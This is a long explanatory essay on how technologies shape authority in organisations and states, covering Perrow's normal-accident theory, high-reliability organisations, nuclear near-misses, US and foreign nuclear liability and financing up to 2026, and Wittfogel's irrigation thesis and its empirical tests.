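In *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986), Stephen Barley described two Massachusetts hospitals that installed identical CT scanners, which build cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. He observed the radiology departments before and after the scanners arrived, and recorded how doctors and technologists divided the decisions.

At one hospital, given the pseudonym Suburban, technologists with experience of CT scanning were soon working with radiologists who knew less about the machine than they did. This embarrassed both sides. The radiologists began to stay away from the scanner, and the technologists ran much of the daily work alone. At the other hospital, Urban, the technologists were new to the scanner. Radiologists gave them detailed instructions, took over the controls and criticised mistakes, and the technologists learned to wait for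 orders. Both departments became less centralised over time, but Suburban went much further. The scanner upset the old division of work in both hospitals, and the new division depended on who understood the machine when it arrived. Two hospitals cannot show how common either outcome is, and since the scanners were new, the departments might have grown more alike later.

Winner mentioned team assembly of cars in Sweden but did not judge how well it worked. *Designed for Learning* (1993), by Paul Adler and Robert Cole, compares a Volvo plant at Uddevalla, in Sweden, with NUMMI, a joint venture between Toyota and General Motors in California. At Uddevalla, small teams built whole cars, and a worker might spend about two hours on a sequence of tasks before repeating it. At NUMMI, cars moved along a conventional line, and workers repeated a standard set of movements roughly every minute. Adler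 and Cole estimated that Uddevalla needed about twice as much labour per car. They argued that NUMMI was better at learning because a standard method made each improvement easy to identify and copy.

Volvo closed Uddevalla in 1993. Christian Berggren replied to Adler and Cole in *NUMMI vs. Uddevalla* (1994) that the Swedish plant had been improving quickly and had caught up with Volvo's conventional assembly line in Gothenburg. He blamed the closure on a collapse in Volvo's sales, which left the company with more factories than it needed. NUMMI and Uddevalla also built different cars for different markets, so comparing their labour hours alone is not a fair test of how they were organised. Team assembly was clearly possible, but it is uncertain whether it could have survived long against Toyota, because a plant that really needed twice the labour would have had to sell its cars at a much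 higher price.

NUMMI gives little support to the idea that such machines need strict command. It occupied a former General Motors factory that had been notorious for absenteeism and conflict, and most of its first workers came from the old plant. Under Toyota's system, the workers helped write the standard procedures they had to follow, and anyone who saw a fault could pull a cord to stop the line. Productivity rose to nearly the level of a Toyota plant in Japan. The line still required everybody to keep the same pace, but it did not require engineers in an office to decide every movement, as they had under General Motors.

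### Perrow's theory of accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, asked how people should organise systems in which a mistake could kill thousands. His question grew out of Woodward's. Perrow (2010), in *From medieval history to smashing the medieval account of organizations*, summarised her result, "to put it crudely", as showing that routine processes allowed central control and non-routine ones required decentralisation. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies need both central control and decentralisation at once.

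He began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. After the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, a relief valve opened to reduce pressure in the reactor and then failed to close, so cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve was shut, but the light they relied on showed only that it had received the signal to close. Other instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. Part of the reactor core melted. Each fault was small, and the operators' actions made sense given what they believed, but nobody had expected the faults to combine in this way.

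Perrow classified systems by two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly see or understand. In a dam, by contrast, the parts mostly affect each other in expected ways. *Tight coupling* means that the parts affect each other so fast that a fault spreads before people can step in. A university is not tightly coupled, since one department can get its timetable wrong without stopping the others. Perrow argued that each combination of these properties suits a different kind of authority.

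| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Most factories: central or local control can work. | Dams: central control works best. |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities: local control works best. | Nuclear power plants: people need central and local control at once. |

Tight coupling favours central control because staff have no time to discuss what to do. Experts have to work out the right response beforehand, and staff have to carry it out at once and without question. Complexity favours local control because no expert can foresee every combination of faults, so the people closest to the equipment need time and freedom to investigate, and sometimes to depart from the instructions. When a system is both tightly coupled and complex, an organisation that drills its staff to obey will handle expected emergencies well and unexpected ones badly, while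 one that lets them improvise is likely to do the opposite.

Perrow thought that no arrangement, including a strict hierarchy, could fully control such systems, and that serious accidents were therefore "normal", meaning bound to happen occasionally. He recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he considered the possible harm too great and the alternatives good enough. He favoured improving other risky systems, including chemical plants and air travel.

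The theory is difficult to test. Perrow placed industries on his chart by judgement, without a measure of complexity or coupling that others could apply and check. If a complex plant runs for forty years without a disaster, a supporter can say its accident has not happened yet. In *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001), Andrew Hopkins also questioned the theory's main example. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged his employer to send out clearer instructions, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. On Hopkins's reading, better management could have prevented the accident. But Perrow's dilemma does not depend on this case, because it applies wherever people must react quickly to a fault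 they do not yet understand.

### Authority that moves

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, thought some organisations had found a way round the dilemma. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues studied US Navy aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They called these *high-reliability organisations* because they did hazardous work continually with very few disasters.

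The carriers combined an elaborate system of ranks with a surprising amount of local control. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), by La Porte and Paula Consolini, describes how this worked. In quiet periods, people followed written procedures and orders from their superiors. When aircraft were taking off and landing in quick succession, authority moved to whoever knew most about the immediate problem, and senior officers might take advice or even direction from juniors. Any sailor who saw something dangerous on the deck could stop a landing. In some emergencies, everyone instead took up roles they had rehearsed.

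Air traffic controllers made a similar change as traffic increased. Colleagues gathered behind a busy controller to watch for conflicts between aircraft, and supervisors became helpers and advisers. This changed who had authority in the control room, and could happen whether a government or a company owned the service. Paul Schulman found less of this rapid switching at Diablo Canyon. *The Negotiated Order of Organizational Reliability* (1993) describes operators, engineers and maintenance staff who understood the plant differently and had to agree before they changed anything. The plant had thousands of written procedures, but the staff kept revising them.

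The organisational psychologist Karl Weick argued in *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987) that central and local control can coexist, because people who share the same training, stories and assumptions can make decisions separately and still act consistently. Shared training can then replace detailed orders, but it takes sustained effort. The Navy drills its crews constantly, and they live on the ship, where their officers can control most of their day. A company that let its staff overrule their managers without paying for the training would not have copied the Navy's arrangement.

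The Berkeley group also studied only organisations with good records, so it could not tell whether accident-prone organisations had the same habits. The group did not find that hierarchy was unnecessary. On a carrier, authority can shift safely partly because everyone knows who will hold it again once the last aircraft has landed.

### Near-accidents with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan put the optimists' view and Perrow's to a harder test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). American nuclear weapons seemed a favourable case for the optimists. Leaders gave safety a very high priority, money was plentiful, crews trained intensively, and there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan searched military records to learn how one had been avoided, and found many more close calls than he had expected.

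One occurred during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He fired at it and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear missiles. The pilots believed a war had started, but an officer stopped them by driving on to the runway flashing his headlights.

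Sagan argued that each backup in a complex system is also another part that can fail or mislead people, though engineers often add backups on the assumption that two safeguards are better than one. The US Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, as a backup. If contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether it had really been attacked. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If the plane had hit the radar, or if a bomb had exploded, commanders in America might have mistaken the accident for the start of a Soviet attack.

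Sagan also found that strict discipline could get in the way of learning. Officers who feared for their careers or their unit's reputation had reasons to conceal mistakes, secrecy kept other units from hearing of them, and investigators often blamed an individual instead of the system. The optimists can reply that somebody caught the error each time, as one would expect in a well-run organisation, but at Volk Field that depended on one officer reaching the runway in time. Sagan's cases can't be used to calculate the chance of disaster, but they do show that an organisation's clean record can owe a good deal to luck.

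American nuclear policy also complicates Winner's claim that the atom bomb must have a rigid, central chain of command. Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) describes an "always/never" dilemma, in which leaders want the weapons always to work when they give the order and never to go off otherwise. Central control helps with "never", but if only the president can authorise a launch, an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing the president. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower therefore gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack had cut them off from him. The United States still had a strict system of command, but its leaders made it less centralised than Winner's description suggests because they believed military necessity required it.

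### From organisations to countries

Herbert Kitschelt, a political scientist, extended Perrow's two dimensions to whole industries and national economies in *Industrial Governance Structures, Innovation Strategies, and the Case of Japan* (1991). He thought that which economic institutions work best depends on the technology, whereas political scientists had mostly argued about whether some countries had better institutions than others. An arrangement that helps a country make cars may be useless or harmful for writing software.

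Kitschelt reasoned from the technology to the organisation and then to the state. Where coupling is loose and the technology is simple, as in textiles or basic machine tools, small firms can experiment separately and the market can select the best results. Tight coupling requires larger investments because people must build and co-ordinate the parts together, so railways and steel favoured large companies with support from banks or governments. Complexity adds uncertainty about whether the technology will work at all. When a technology is both very complex and tightly coupled, as in nuclear power and aerospace, private investors face high costs and a high chance of failure, so Kitschelt expected the state to take a leading role. For complex but more loosely coupled technologies, such as software and biotechnology, he expected networks of firms and research institutes to do better.

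Countries cannot easily rebuild their banks, laws and ministries for each new industry, so Kitschelt expected them to succeed in industries whose technology suited the institutions they already had. His main example was Japan, whose companies and ministries had done very well in cars and consumer electronics but less well in aircraft and software. A general theory of Japanese superiority could not explain this pattern.

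Kitschelt's scheme has the same weakness as Perrow's, since the classification of each industry depends on judgement. With a few categories and many possible explanations for a country's success, it is also easy to find a match after the event. The closest large test is of a related theory. Peter Hall and David Soskice argued in *Varieties of Capitalism* (2001) that market-led economies such as the United States are better at radical innovation, while more co-ordinated ones such as Germany are better at gradual improvement. In 2004 Mark Zachary Taylor checked this against decades of patent data and found that the predicted pattern disappeared when he excluded the United States. This does not refute Kitschelt, who sorted technologies differently, but it shows the risk of inferring a general law from a few famous national successes.

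Later events have also weakened some of the links. SpaceX, a private company, now launches more rockets than any government, though it depended heavily on public money, through NASA contracts, in its early years. Changes to railways bear on the arguments of both Kitschelt and Chandler. In 1988 Sweden separated its tracks from its trains and gave them to different state bodies. Britain went further in the 1990s, selling the tracks to one company and letting about 25 others run the passenger services. The trains kept running, because drivers from different companies can obey the same signals. But the division had drawbacks. In October 2000 a train derailed on a cracked rail at Hatfield, north of London, killing four people. The track company and its maintenance contractor had known for months that the rail was faulty and had not replaced it.

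## What did governments have to provide before nuclear power stations were built?

Kitschelt expected the state to lead in nuclear power, and in the United States it did at first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a virtual monopoly on the technology, under a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and ruled out private commercial use (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*). Congress did this mainly to keep the technology secret and to build more bombs, so the monopoly is poor evidence of what a power station needs.

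Congress reversed course in 1954, also because of the Cold War. The country had no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared losing prestige if the Soviet Union developed it first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own and run reactors under licence, while the government kept ownership of the fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission then offered to do research in its own laboratories, pay for some of the companies' research and lend them fuel free for seven years. The companies would pay for building the stations and for the other running costs.

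By August 1955 five companies or groups of companies had announced plans, two of them without this help. Those two still relied on earlier publicly funded work. AEC reactors had already produced electricity, and the US Navy had paid to develop a reactor for its submarines, the pressurised-water reactor, which is now the most common type in power stations.

### Why companies wanted a liability cap

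Private owners would also have to pay for accidents. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's nuclear business, warned Congress in 1954 that one accident could cost more than all the assets of a contractor or its insurer. The owners asked Congress for protection and eventually got a *liability cap*, a legal limit on what a company must pay for the harm an accident causes. George Mazuzan and J. Samuel Walker recount this in *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history they wrote at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses American reactors.

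Insurers had no accident record to base prices on, and even the largest of them together could not cover the worst case. By May 1956 they had formed three pools that offered about $60 million of cover for each plant, four times the most they had offered any other industry. Philip Sporn, who ran a large electricity company, pointed out that only working reactors could supply the data insurers needed, but companies would not run reactors until somebody covered the risk.

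In 1957 the Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the damage from a severe accident at a reactor about thirty miles from a major city. If the reactor released half of its radioactive products into the air in the worst weather, the accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. The few experts willing to guess put the yearly chance of a major release from one reactor between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For a $7 billion loss, the average cost would be between $7 and $70,000 a year, a range too wide to be much help in setting a premium. Even with the correct premium, insurers would not have collected enough to pay out $7 billion if the accident came in the first year.

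The utilities' position hardened as Congress considered the problem. In 1955 the president of Consolidated Edison said the lack of insurance would not delay its reactor near New York. A year later he said the company would build the reactor but would not load fuel until somebody solved the insurance problem. McCune told Congress in 1957 that General Electric would stop work on the Dresden station in Illinois unless a law passed. The companies wanted protection, and nobody tested whether they would carry out their threats. But the threats were believable, because a utility could build a coal station instead without risking the whole company.

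Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year. The government promised up to $500 million on top of the $60 million from private insurers, and the law limited the companies' liability to the total. A congressional staff director had suggested the $500 million without any calculation, as the halfway point between zero and a billion dollars. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, accepted it because he did not want to give the industry "a blank check".

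The Atomic Energy Commission had proposed unlimited government cover, which would have protected the companies just as well and guaranteed full compensation to victims. The companies needed someone else to take on the risk of a catastrophe, while the $560 million ceiling mainly protected the federal budget.

Government ownership was another possibility. Representative Chet Holifield thought it reckless to let private companies build reactors near cities when insurers would not cover the full risk, and he wanted them built on isolated government sites. He and Senator Albert Gore proposed that the Atomic Energy Commission build six pilot stations of different designs. The Senate passed their bill in 1956, but the House voted 203 to 191 to send it back to committee, and it never became law.

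### Who pays for an accident?

The government no longer provides the second layer of cover for large reactors. In 1975 Congress began to replace it with a mutual scheme, in which the owners of all large reactors must contribute if an accident at any one of them exhausts the private insurance. Owners initially had to contribute up to $5 million per reactor. By 1982 the scheme included 80 reactors and could raise $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, this matched the original $560 million of cover without the government's guarantee.

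Congress later raised the contributions sharply. The current figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Who pays | 1957 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $60 million | $500 million per site |
| Federal government | Next $500 million | Nothing, for large reactors |
| Owners of all large reactors | Nothing | $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or about $15 billion |
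| Extra 5 per cent from the same owners | Nothing | About $0.75 billion |
| Total | $560 million | About $16.3 billion |
| Damage above the total | Congress decides | Congress decides |

Suppose an accident at one large reactor caused $10 billion of damage to the public. Private insurers would pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners, including the company that had the accident, would each pay $100 million per reactor to cover the other $9.5 billion. They have to pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so victims might wait just over four years for the last of the money. Under the 1957 rules, victims would have had a legal right to only $560 million, or roughly $6.4 billion in today's prices.

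No American accident has come close to requiring the second layer of cover. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island, out of the $140 million of private cover then available. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the cap comes with a guaranteed fund, from which victims can collect without proving negligence. The critics are right that the public carries the risk above the cap, but abolishing the cap would remove only part of the subsidy. A company worth $5 billion cannot pay $50 billion in damages, so the public would still bear much of the cost.

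Japan's experience suggests that private companies don't always need a cap on their liability. Its 1961 law makes operators liable without limit, and private utilities built most of the country's more than 50 reactors under it. But the law also provides for government help when damages exceed the required insurance, and unlimited liability was possible partly because people expected the state to step in. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90 billion of damage, according to press estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service. The government financed the compensation and took control of the station's owner, Tokyo Electric Power.

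Equipment suppliers are just as wary of accident claims. A 2010 law in India allowed operators to recover damages from the makers of faulty parts. After it passed, General Electric and Westinghouse built nothing there, while Russia's state company kept building at Kudankulam. The comparison is loose because Russia had agreed to work at that site long before the law, but it suggests that a state-owned supplier can accept risks that private shareholders will not. India's parliament dropped the provision in December 2025.

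### Promoter and regulator

The 1954 Act required the AEC to encourage civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from it, while the AEC continued to make weapons. Within two years, promotion and safety were in conflict. A group led by the utility Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts advised that too little was known to be sure the reactor would be safe there. Before the commissioners decided, their chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony.

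The commissioners granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. One explained that they would not normally grant one while safety questions remained open, but that waiting might delay an important programme. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, although no significant amount of radioactivity escaped the site.

One reason to keep both jobs in one agency while the industry was young was that few people understood reactors. Most of them worked for the AEC or its laboratories, and a separate regulator might have struggled to recruit them. In 1957, congressional staff advised against a split for that reason. By the early 1970s the industry was much larger, and the AEC had lost public trust in disputes over emergency cooling, radiation limits and waste. Congress split the AEC in 1974, giving safety and licensing to the NRC and research and development to an agency that later became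 part of the Department of Energy.

Walker and Wellock show that supporters of nuclear power also wanted a separate licensing agency. President Nixon asked for one after the Arab oil embargo, hoping it would approve stations faster. Having one agency both promote and regulate nuclear power may have helped the industry to start, but American reactors have run without that arrangement for half a century.

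### Other countries' routes

France had nationalised its electricity industry in 1946, so the government did not have to persuade private utilities to build reactors. After the oil crisis of 1973, the government ordered a rapid programme from the state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), which eventually brought 58 pressurised-water reactors into service. The reactors were built in a few standard series, the first based on a Westinghouse design. Manufacturers could invest in factories because they knew one customer would keep ordering the same parts. EDF borrowed with state backing and recovered the money from households and firms that had no other supplier.

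Later French reactors cost more for their size than the early ones, despite state ownership and a standard design. When EDF began building another at Flamanville in 2007, its engineers and suppliers had not completed a new reactor in France for years. EDF expected to finish it in about five years but did not connect it to the grid until December 2024.

In the Soviet Union, ministries designed, paid for, built and ran the stations. They could do this without private investors, insurers or an effective independent regulator, and no nuclear liability law limited what the state might pay. The state could also withhold safety information from its own staff. Tests in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods in one type of reactor could briefly raise its power, but the operators at Chernobyl had no clear warning of this before their reactor exploded in 1986. People living nearby suffered greatly.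 The Soviet government paid for the clean-up and resettlement, and Ukraine, Belarus and Russia inherited the remaining costs.

State-owned bodies built Britain's first nuclear stations. When the government sold the electricity industry around 1990, it withdrew the nuclear stations from the sale because investors would not take on the unknown cost of dismantling them and dealing with their waste. It sold the eight newest in 1996 and kept the older ones. Electricity prices then fell, and by 2002 the private owner, British Energy, needed an emergency government loan. The state later took on much of the cost of dealing with the company's old fuel.

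For Hinkley Point C, the first new British station in decades, the government used a *contract for difference*. For 35 years, electricity customers make up the difference when the market price is below £92.50 a megawatt-hour, in 2012 prices, and the station pays back the difference when the price is above that. The contract protects the owners from low prices but not from construction overruns. The estimated construction cost rose from £18 billion in 2016 to between £31 billion and £35 billion in 2024, both in 2015 prices. The money came from EDF and a Chinese state company, so it was not exactly private.

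Hitachi abandoned a planned station at Wylfa in Wales, although the British government had offered to take a one-third stake, provide the debt and guarantee a price for its electricity. For Sizewell C, approved in 2025, the government took 44.9 per cent of the shares and arranged most of the debt, and customers began paying for it through their electricity bills during construction.

Russia offers financing along with its reactors. At Akkuyu in Turkey, the Russian state company Rosatom pays for and owns the station, and a Turkish state company has agreed to buy part of the electricity at a fixed price for 15 years. In Egypt, a Russian state loan of $25 billion covers most of the cost of the El Dabaa station, which Egypt will own. A country can therefore get a reactor without raising all the capital itself, but it then depends on another state for decades.

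| Route | Construction risk | Accident risk | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Utilities, and often their customers | Insurers and all reactor owners, up to the cap | Federal government promised to take it, but most remains at the stations |
| France | EDF, its customers and the state | EDF up to a cap, then the state up to a higher limit | EDF pays, and a state agency handles disposal |
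| Soviet Union | State | State, and victims it did not fully compensate | State |
| Britain, before privatisation | State-owned utilities and their customers | Operator up to a cap, then the state | State-owned bodies |
| Britain, Hinkley Point C | EDF and its Chinese partner | Operator up to a cap, then the state | Operator pays into a fund, and the government takes the waste for a fee |
| Russian-owned station in Turkey | Rosatom | Project company, up to a cap | Project company pays, and Russia may take back used fuel |

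Finland came closest to building a large modern reactor privately. Industrial firms and power companies jointly own the utility TVO and buy its electricity at cost, so its Olkiluoto 3 reactor needed no government-guaranteed price. TVO ordered the reactor in 2003 at a fixed price of about €3 billion. It entered regular service in 2023, fourteen years late, after costs had roughly tripled. The French supplier Areva bore much of the overrun, and its majority owner, the French state, had to rescue it. Finland's nuclear companies also built their own underground waste repository, so building one does not require a state agency.

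In the United States, companies built and ran reactors for decades without a permanent place for the waste. A 1982 law committed the federal government to start taking used fuel in 1998. The government never opened a repository, and it has paid utilities billions of dollars for failing to take the fuel. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has not resumed funding for the planned site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and that in January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to host new sites.

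### Public support in 2025 and 2026

Technology companies that need electricity for data centres have begun to act as guaranteed customers. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy 20 years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner is restarting. Google signed a 25-year agreement in 2025 to support the restart of Duane Arnold in Iowa. Amazon has invested in the reactor developer X-energy, and Meta has signed agreements with several nuclear companies. These contracts serve much the same purpose as Britain's guaranteed price, without using public money.

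The government has still provided loans. In September 2026 the Department of Energy completed a loan of up to $1.9 billion to restart Duane Arnold (Proctor, 2026, *DOE Closes $1.9-Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant*). It has also offered a loan of up to $5 billion to increase output at eight existing stations (Patel, 2026, *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan*). These loans don't prove that the projects needed public money. Google and the owner of Duane Arnold had announced the restart almost a year before the loan closed, and companies will take cheap government credit even when they don't need it.

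New large reactors are a better test. The last two built in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, had about $12 billion of federal loan guarantees, and electricity customers paid some of the financing costs before the reactors opened. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) offered $17.5 billion in conditional loans to buy parts for ten more reactors of the same Westinghouse design, the AP1000. Westinghouse and a partner company must first put $500 million each into every pair of reactors. McDermott and Daly (2026), in *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans*, note that these are not construction loans, and that Vogtle finished years late and billions of dollars over budget. The offer helps restart the factories that make the parts, but somebody still has to agree to pay for any similar delays and overruns in building the ten reactors.

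The government has also made licensing cheaper and faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut fees for developers of advanced reactors, and the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* gives their 2026 rate as $154 an hour for certain work, compared with the usual $337. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. In October 2026 the NRC renewed its approval of the AP1000, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification* (2026), so it need not re-examine the whole design for every site. The ADVANCE Act also required the NRC to avoid limiting the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily, which moves the regulator slightly back towards the AEC's double duty of promoting and regulating nuclear power, without restoring it.

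In November 2026 the NRC allowed the chemical company Dow to build a station in Texas with X-energy's gas-cooled reactors (Patel, 2026, *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow's Xe-100 HTGR*). Dow wants the heat and power for its own factory, so it does not need a guaranteed price. But X-energy has a federal cost-sharing award for the project. Each reactor is also designed for about 80 megawatts, and reactors below 100 megawatts still fall under the original form of Price-Anderson, under which the government covers damage above the private insurance, up to a total of $560 million. Young (2026), in *Is nuclear finally moving faster?*, cautions that costs remain high and that some other projects are in trouble.

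Few, if any, commercial power reactors under construction in 2026 lack public support. Some American companies are paying for small test reactors themselves under a federal programme that began in 2025, but these are not power stations, and their builders rely on the Department of Energy to authorise them. China, which is building the most reactors, uses state-owned companies. Poland has no old nuclear industry to protect, yet its first station will belong to a state-owned company, which agreed the main commercial terms for it in September (Proctor, 2026, *Bechtel-Westinghouse Group, PEJ Agree on Terms for Poland's First Nuclear Power Plant*). Latecomers' choices do not rule out lock-in as an explanation, because countries such as Turkey and Egypt got both their reactors and their finance from the same foreign state.

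### The jobs somebody had to do

Every large programme needed a tested design, a supply of fuel, investors who could wait a decade or more for income and survive a large cost overrun, and a guarantor for accident costs that no single company could pay. In the Soviet Union and France, the state met most of these needs itself. Elsewhere, captive customers, industrial owners, technology companies or a foreign government met some of them. Nuclear power therefore never required a state monopoly, but no country has yet built a large nuclear industry without substantial public help.

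Governments have found accident cover the hardest thing to leave to the market. American owners of large reactors now pay into a shared fund instead of relying on a federal guarantee, but they do so because the law requires all of them to join, limits what they owe and leaves Congress to deal with any damage beyond that limit. Governments did not have to provide an independent regulator or a permanent waste site before reactors were built. Countries opened reactors without either, which left the public exposed to risks and costs that a more careful government would have dealt with first.

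## Do irrigation and nuclear power go with authoritarian government?

Of the first five countries to connect a sizeable nuclear reactor to the grid, Britain, the United States, France and Italy were democracies, and the Soviet Union was not. Nuclear power therefore does not require an authoritarian government, but it might still be strongly compatible with one. Researchers have compared many countries to see whether nuclear power and irrigation are linked to authoritarian government.

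### Wittfogel's despots

The historian Karl August Wittfogel argued in *Oriental Despotism* (1957) that large waterworks produce despotism. Where rain is scarce but a big river is near, farmers can grow plenty of food if somebody dams the river, digs canals and keeps them clear of silt. No single village can do this, and Wittfogel thought it took a central authority that could call up thousands of labourers and decide who got water and when. The same officials could also build roads and raise armies, and a ruler who controlled the water had little to fear from revolt. His examples included Egypt, Mesopotamia, India, China and the early civilisations of Mexico and the Andes. He made an exception for places such as Japan, where the terrain split the water supply into small systems that local groups could manage.

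In Winner's terms, Wittfogel argued from an internal condition, that big canals need central command, to an external one, that this command takes over the state. Archaeologists objected that in several regions states had existed for centuries before anyone built large canals. Newer evidence is more favourable to his theory, at least for Mesopotamia. Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring (2023) studied ancient settlements in southern Iraq that were left dry when rivers changed course. States were more likely to form there, and people built canals. But the three economists concluded that people accepted a government because it provided something they all needed, which is very different from despotism.

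Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2017), in *Irrigation and Autocracy*, tested whether places that once depended on irrigation are less democratic today. They could not simply compare how much land countries irrigate now. Modern pumps have spread irrigation to places that never relied on it, and a powerful government may build canals because it is already powerful. They used climate and geography instead. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had divided the world into squares about nine kilometres across and calculated how much irrigation could raise crop yields in each. From this the economists worked out a country's

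irrigation potential = land where irrigation would more than double yields ÷ all land suitable for farming.

Bentzen and colleagues scored countries by irrigation potential, with Egypt at 1 and Britain and Denmark at 0. They found that countries whose agriculture depended on irrigation are about six points less democratic than countries with rain-fed agriculture, on a 21-point scale from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). Six points could separate a fairly secure democracy at +8 from a mixed regime at +2. Within countries, people in districts with high irrigation potential also had less favourable views of democracy.

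An average difference of six points is large, but it does not show that irrigation requires authoritarian government. Namibia has slightly more irrigation potential than Jordan, 0.56 against 0.54, yet Namibians choose their government in competitive elections while Jordan's king appoints the prime minister. Dry countries also cluster together, especially in the Middle East, North Africa and Central Asia, where they have much else in common. The economists controlled for natural resources, religion and colonial history, among other things, but neighbouring countries influence each other, so there are fewer independent cases than countries.

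*Irrigation and Autocracy* explains the link differently from Wittfogel. Its abstract says that irrigation let landed elites in dry areas "monopolize water and arable land". A family rich enough to build and own a canal could attract tenants who had nowhere else to farm, and its descendants had good reason to oppose democracy. Islam (1997) found some evidence of this in Punjab, where districts with more canal irrigation in the early 1920s also had more land worked by tenants, with a correlation of 0.58. According to ScienceNordic's *Irrigation is the source of inequality*, Wingender and his colleagues found that farmland ownership in the early to mid twentieth century was most unequal where irrigation potential was highest.

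If this is right, irrigation favoured authoritarian government because it created something valuable that a few people could seize, not because canals required a despot. The effect outlasted the farming economy that produced it. A government might weaken the link by breaking up the large estates, without changing the canals.

### Farmers who ran their own canals

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of irrigation without a central authority in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Around Valencia in Spain, farmers who share a canal have met for at least 550 years to agree rules and choose officials. The heads of the canals sit as a court outside the cathedral every Thursday and settle disputes on the spot. When water is short, farmers take turns. The next farmer in line is usually waiting beside the canal and will notice if a neighbour takes too much, so the system needs few inspectors.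 In the northern Philippines, nine farmers' associations maintained a dam of brushwood and stones that floods could wash away several times a year. Their members gave about 16,000 days of labour to it in 1980. Wittfogel had thought that such work needed a ruler who could conscript people.

On the Indonesian island of Bali, rice farmers belong to *subaks*, associations whose members share a water source. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing found that farmers along a whole river co-ordinated their planting through a network of water temples. There was not enough water for every subak to plant at once, but if each planted when it liked, rats and insects could move from one ripening field to the next all year. The temple calendar balanced these problems by having neighbouring subaks leave their fields fallow together. In the 1970s the Indonesian government urged farmers to plant new rice varieties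 as often as possible. Pests multiplied, and many farmers went back to the temple schedules.

Those who think irrigation favours elites reply that self-government of this kind is unstable, because many small farmers have to keep bargaining with each other. Its survival for five centuries in Valencia is good evidence against that. A stronger objection is that none of these systems is nearly as large as those on the Nile or the Yellow River, and Wittfogel had already exempted small ones. The farmers also didn't live in democracies for most of this time. Valencia's irrigators elected their officials under medieval kings and under General Franco, and Bali had its own kings, although historians disagree about how far they controlled the water. These cases refute the internal claim for small and medium-sized canals, but they are much weaker evidence about which form of national government goes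 with irrigation.

### Grain and tax collectors

*The Origin of the State* (2022), by Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali, argues that the type of crop mattered more than irrigation in the rise of early states. Farmers must harvest wheat or rice at a known time and store it for months, so a tax collector or a bandit knows when to come and can take grain that will keep. Cassava can stay in the ground until it is needed, and it rots within days of being dug up. People who grow grain therefore have more to fear from robbers, and a ruler who offers protection can take payment in grain.

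Mayshar and his colleagues tested whether the crops a society could grow affected its hierarchy, using premodern societies described by ethnographers. To avoid confusing cause and effect, they used the land's natural suitability for different crops. Societies had more complex hierarchies where the land could yield many more calories from cereals than from roots and tubers. Fertile land by itself made no difference, which counts against the older idea that states arose wherever farmers could produce a surplus.

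This is a serious problem for Wittfogel's argument, because nearly all his hydraulic societies grew cereals, and he could not tell whether the canals or the grain had made their rulers strong. But the cereal theory does not easily explain Hawaii, where powerful chiefs ruled over irrigated fields of taro, a root crop, before Europeans arrived.

The cereal theory competes less directly with Bentzen and colleagues' theory, because it explains where people came to have rulers, while theirs explains why some countries are still autocratic. Britain and Denmark, for example, grew cereals for thousands of years and still became democracies. The two theories also share the idea that rulers do well where they can easily find and take what farmers produce. In Egypt, where farmers grew grain on land irrigated by the Nile, officials measured the height of the flood, predicted the harvest from it and set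 taxes to match.

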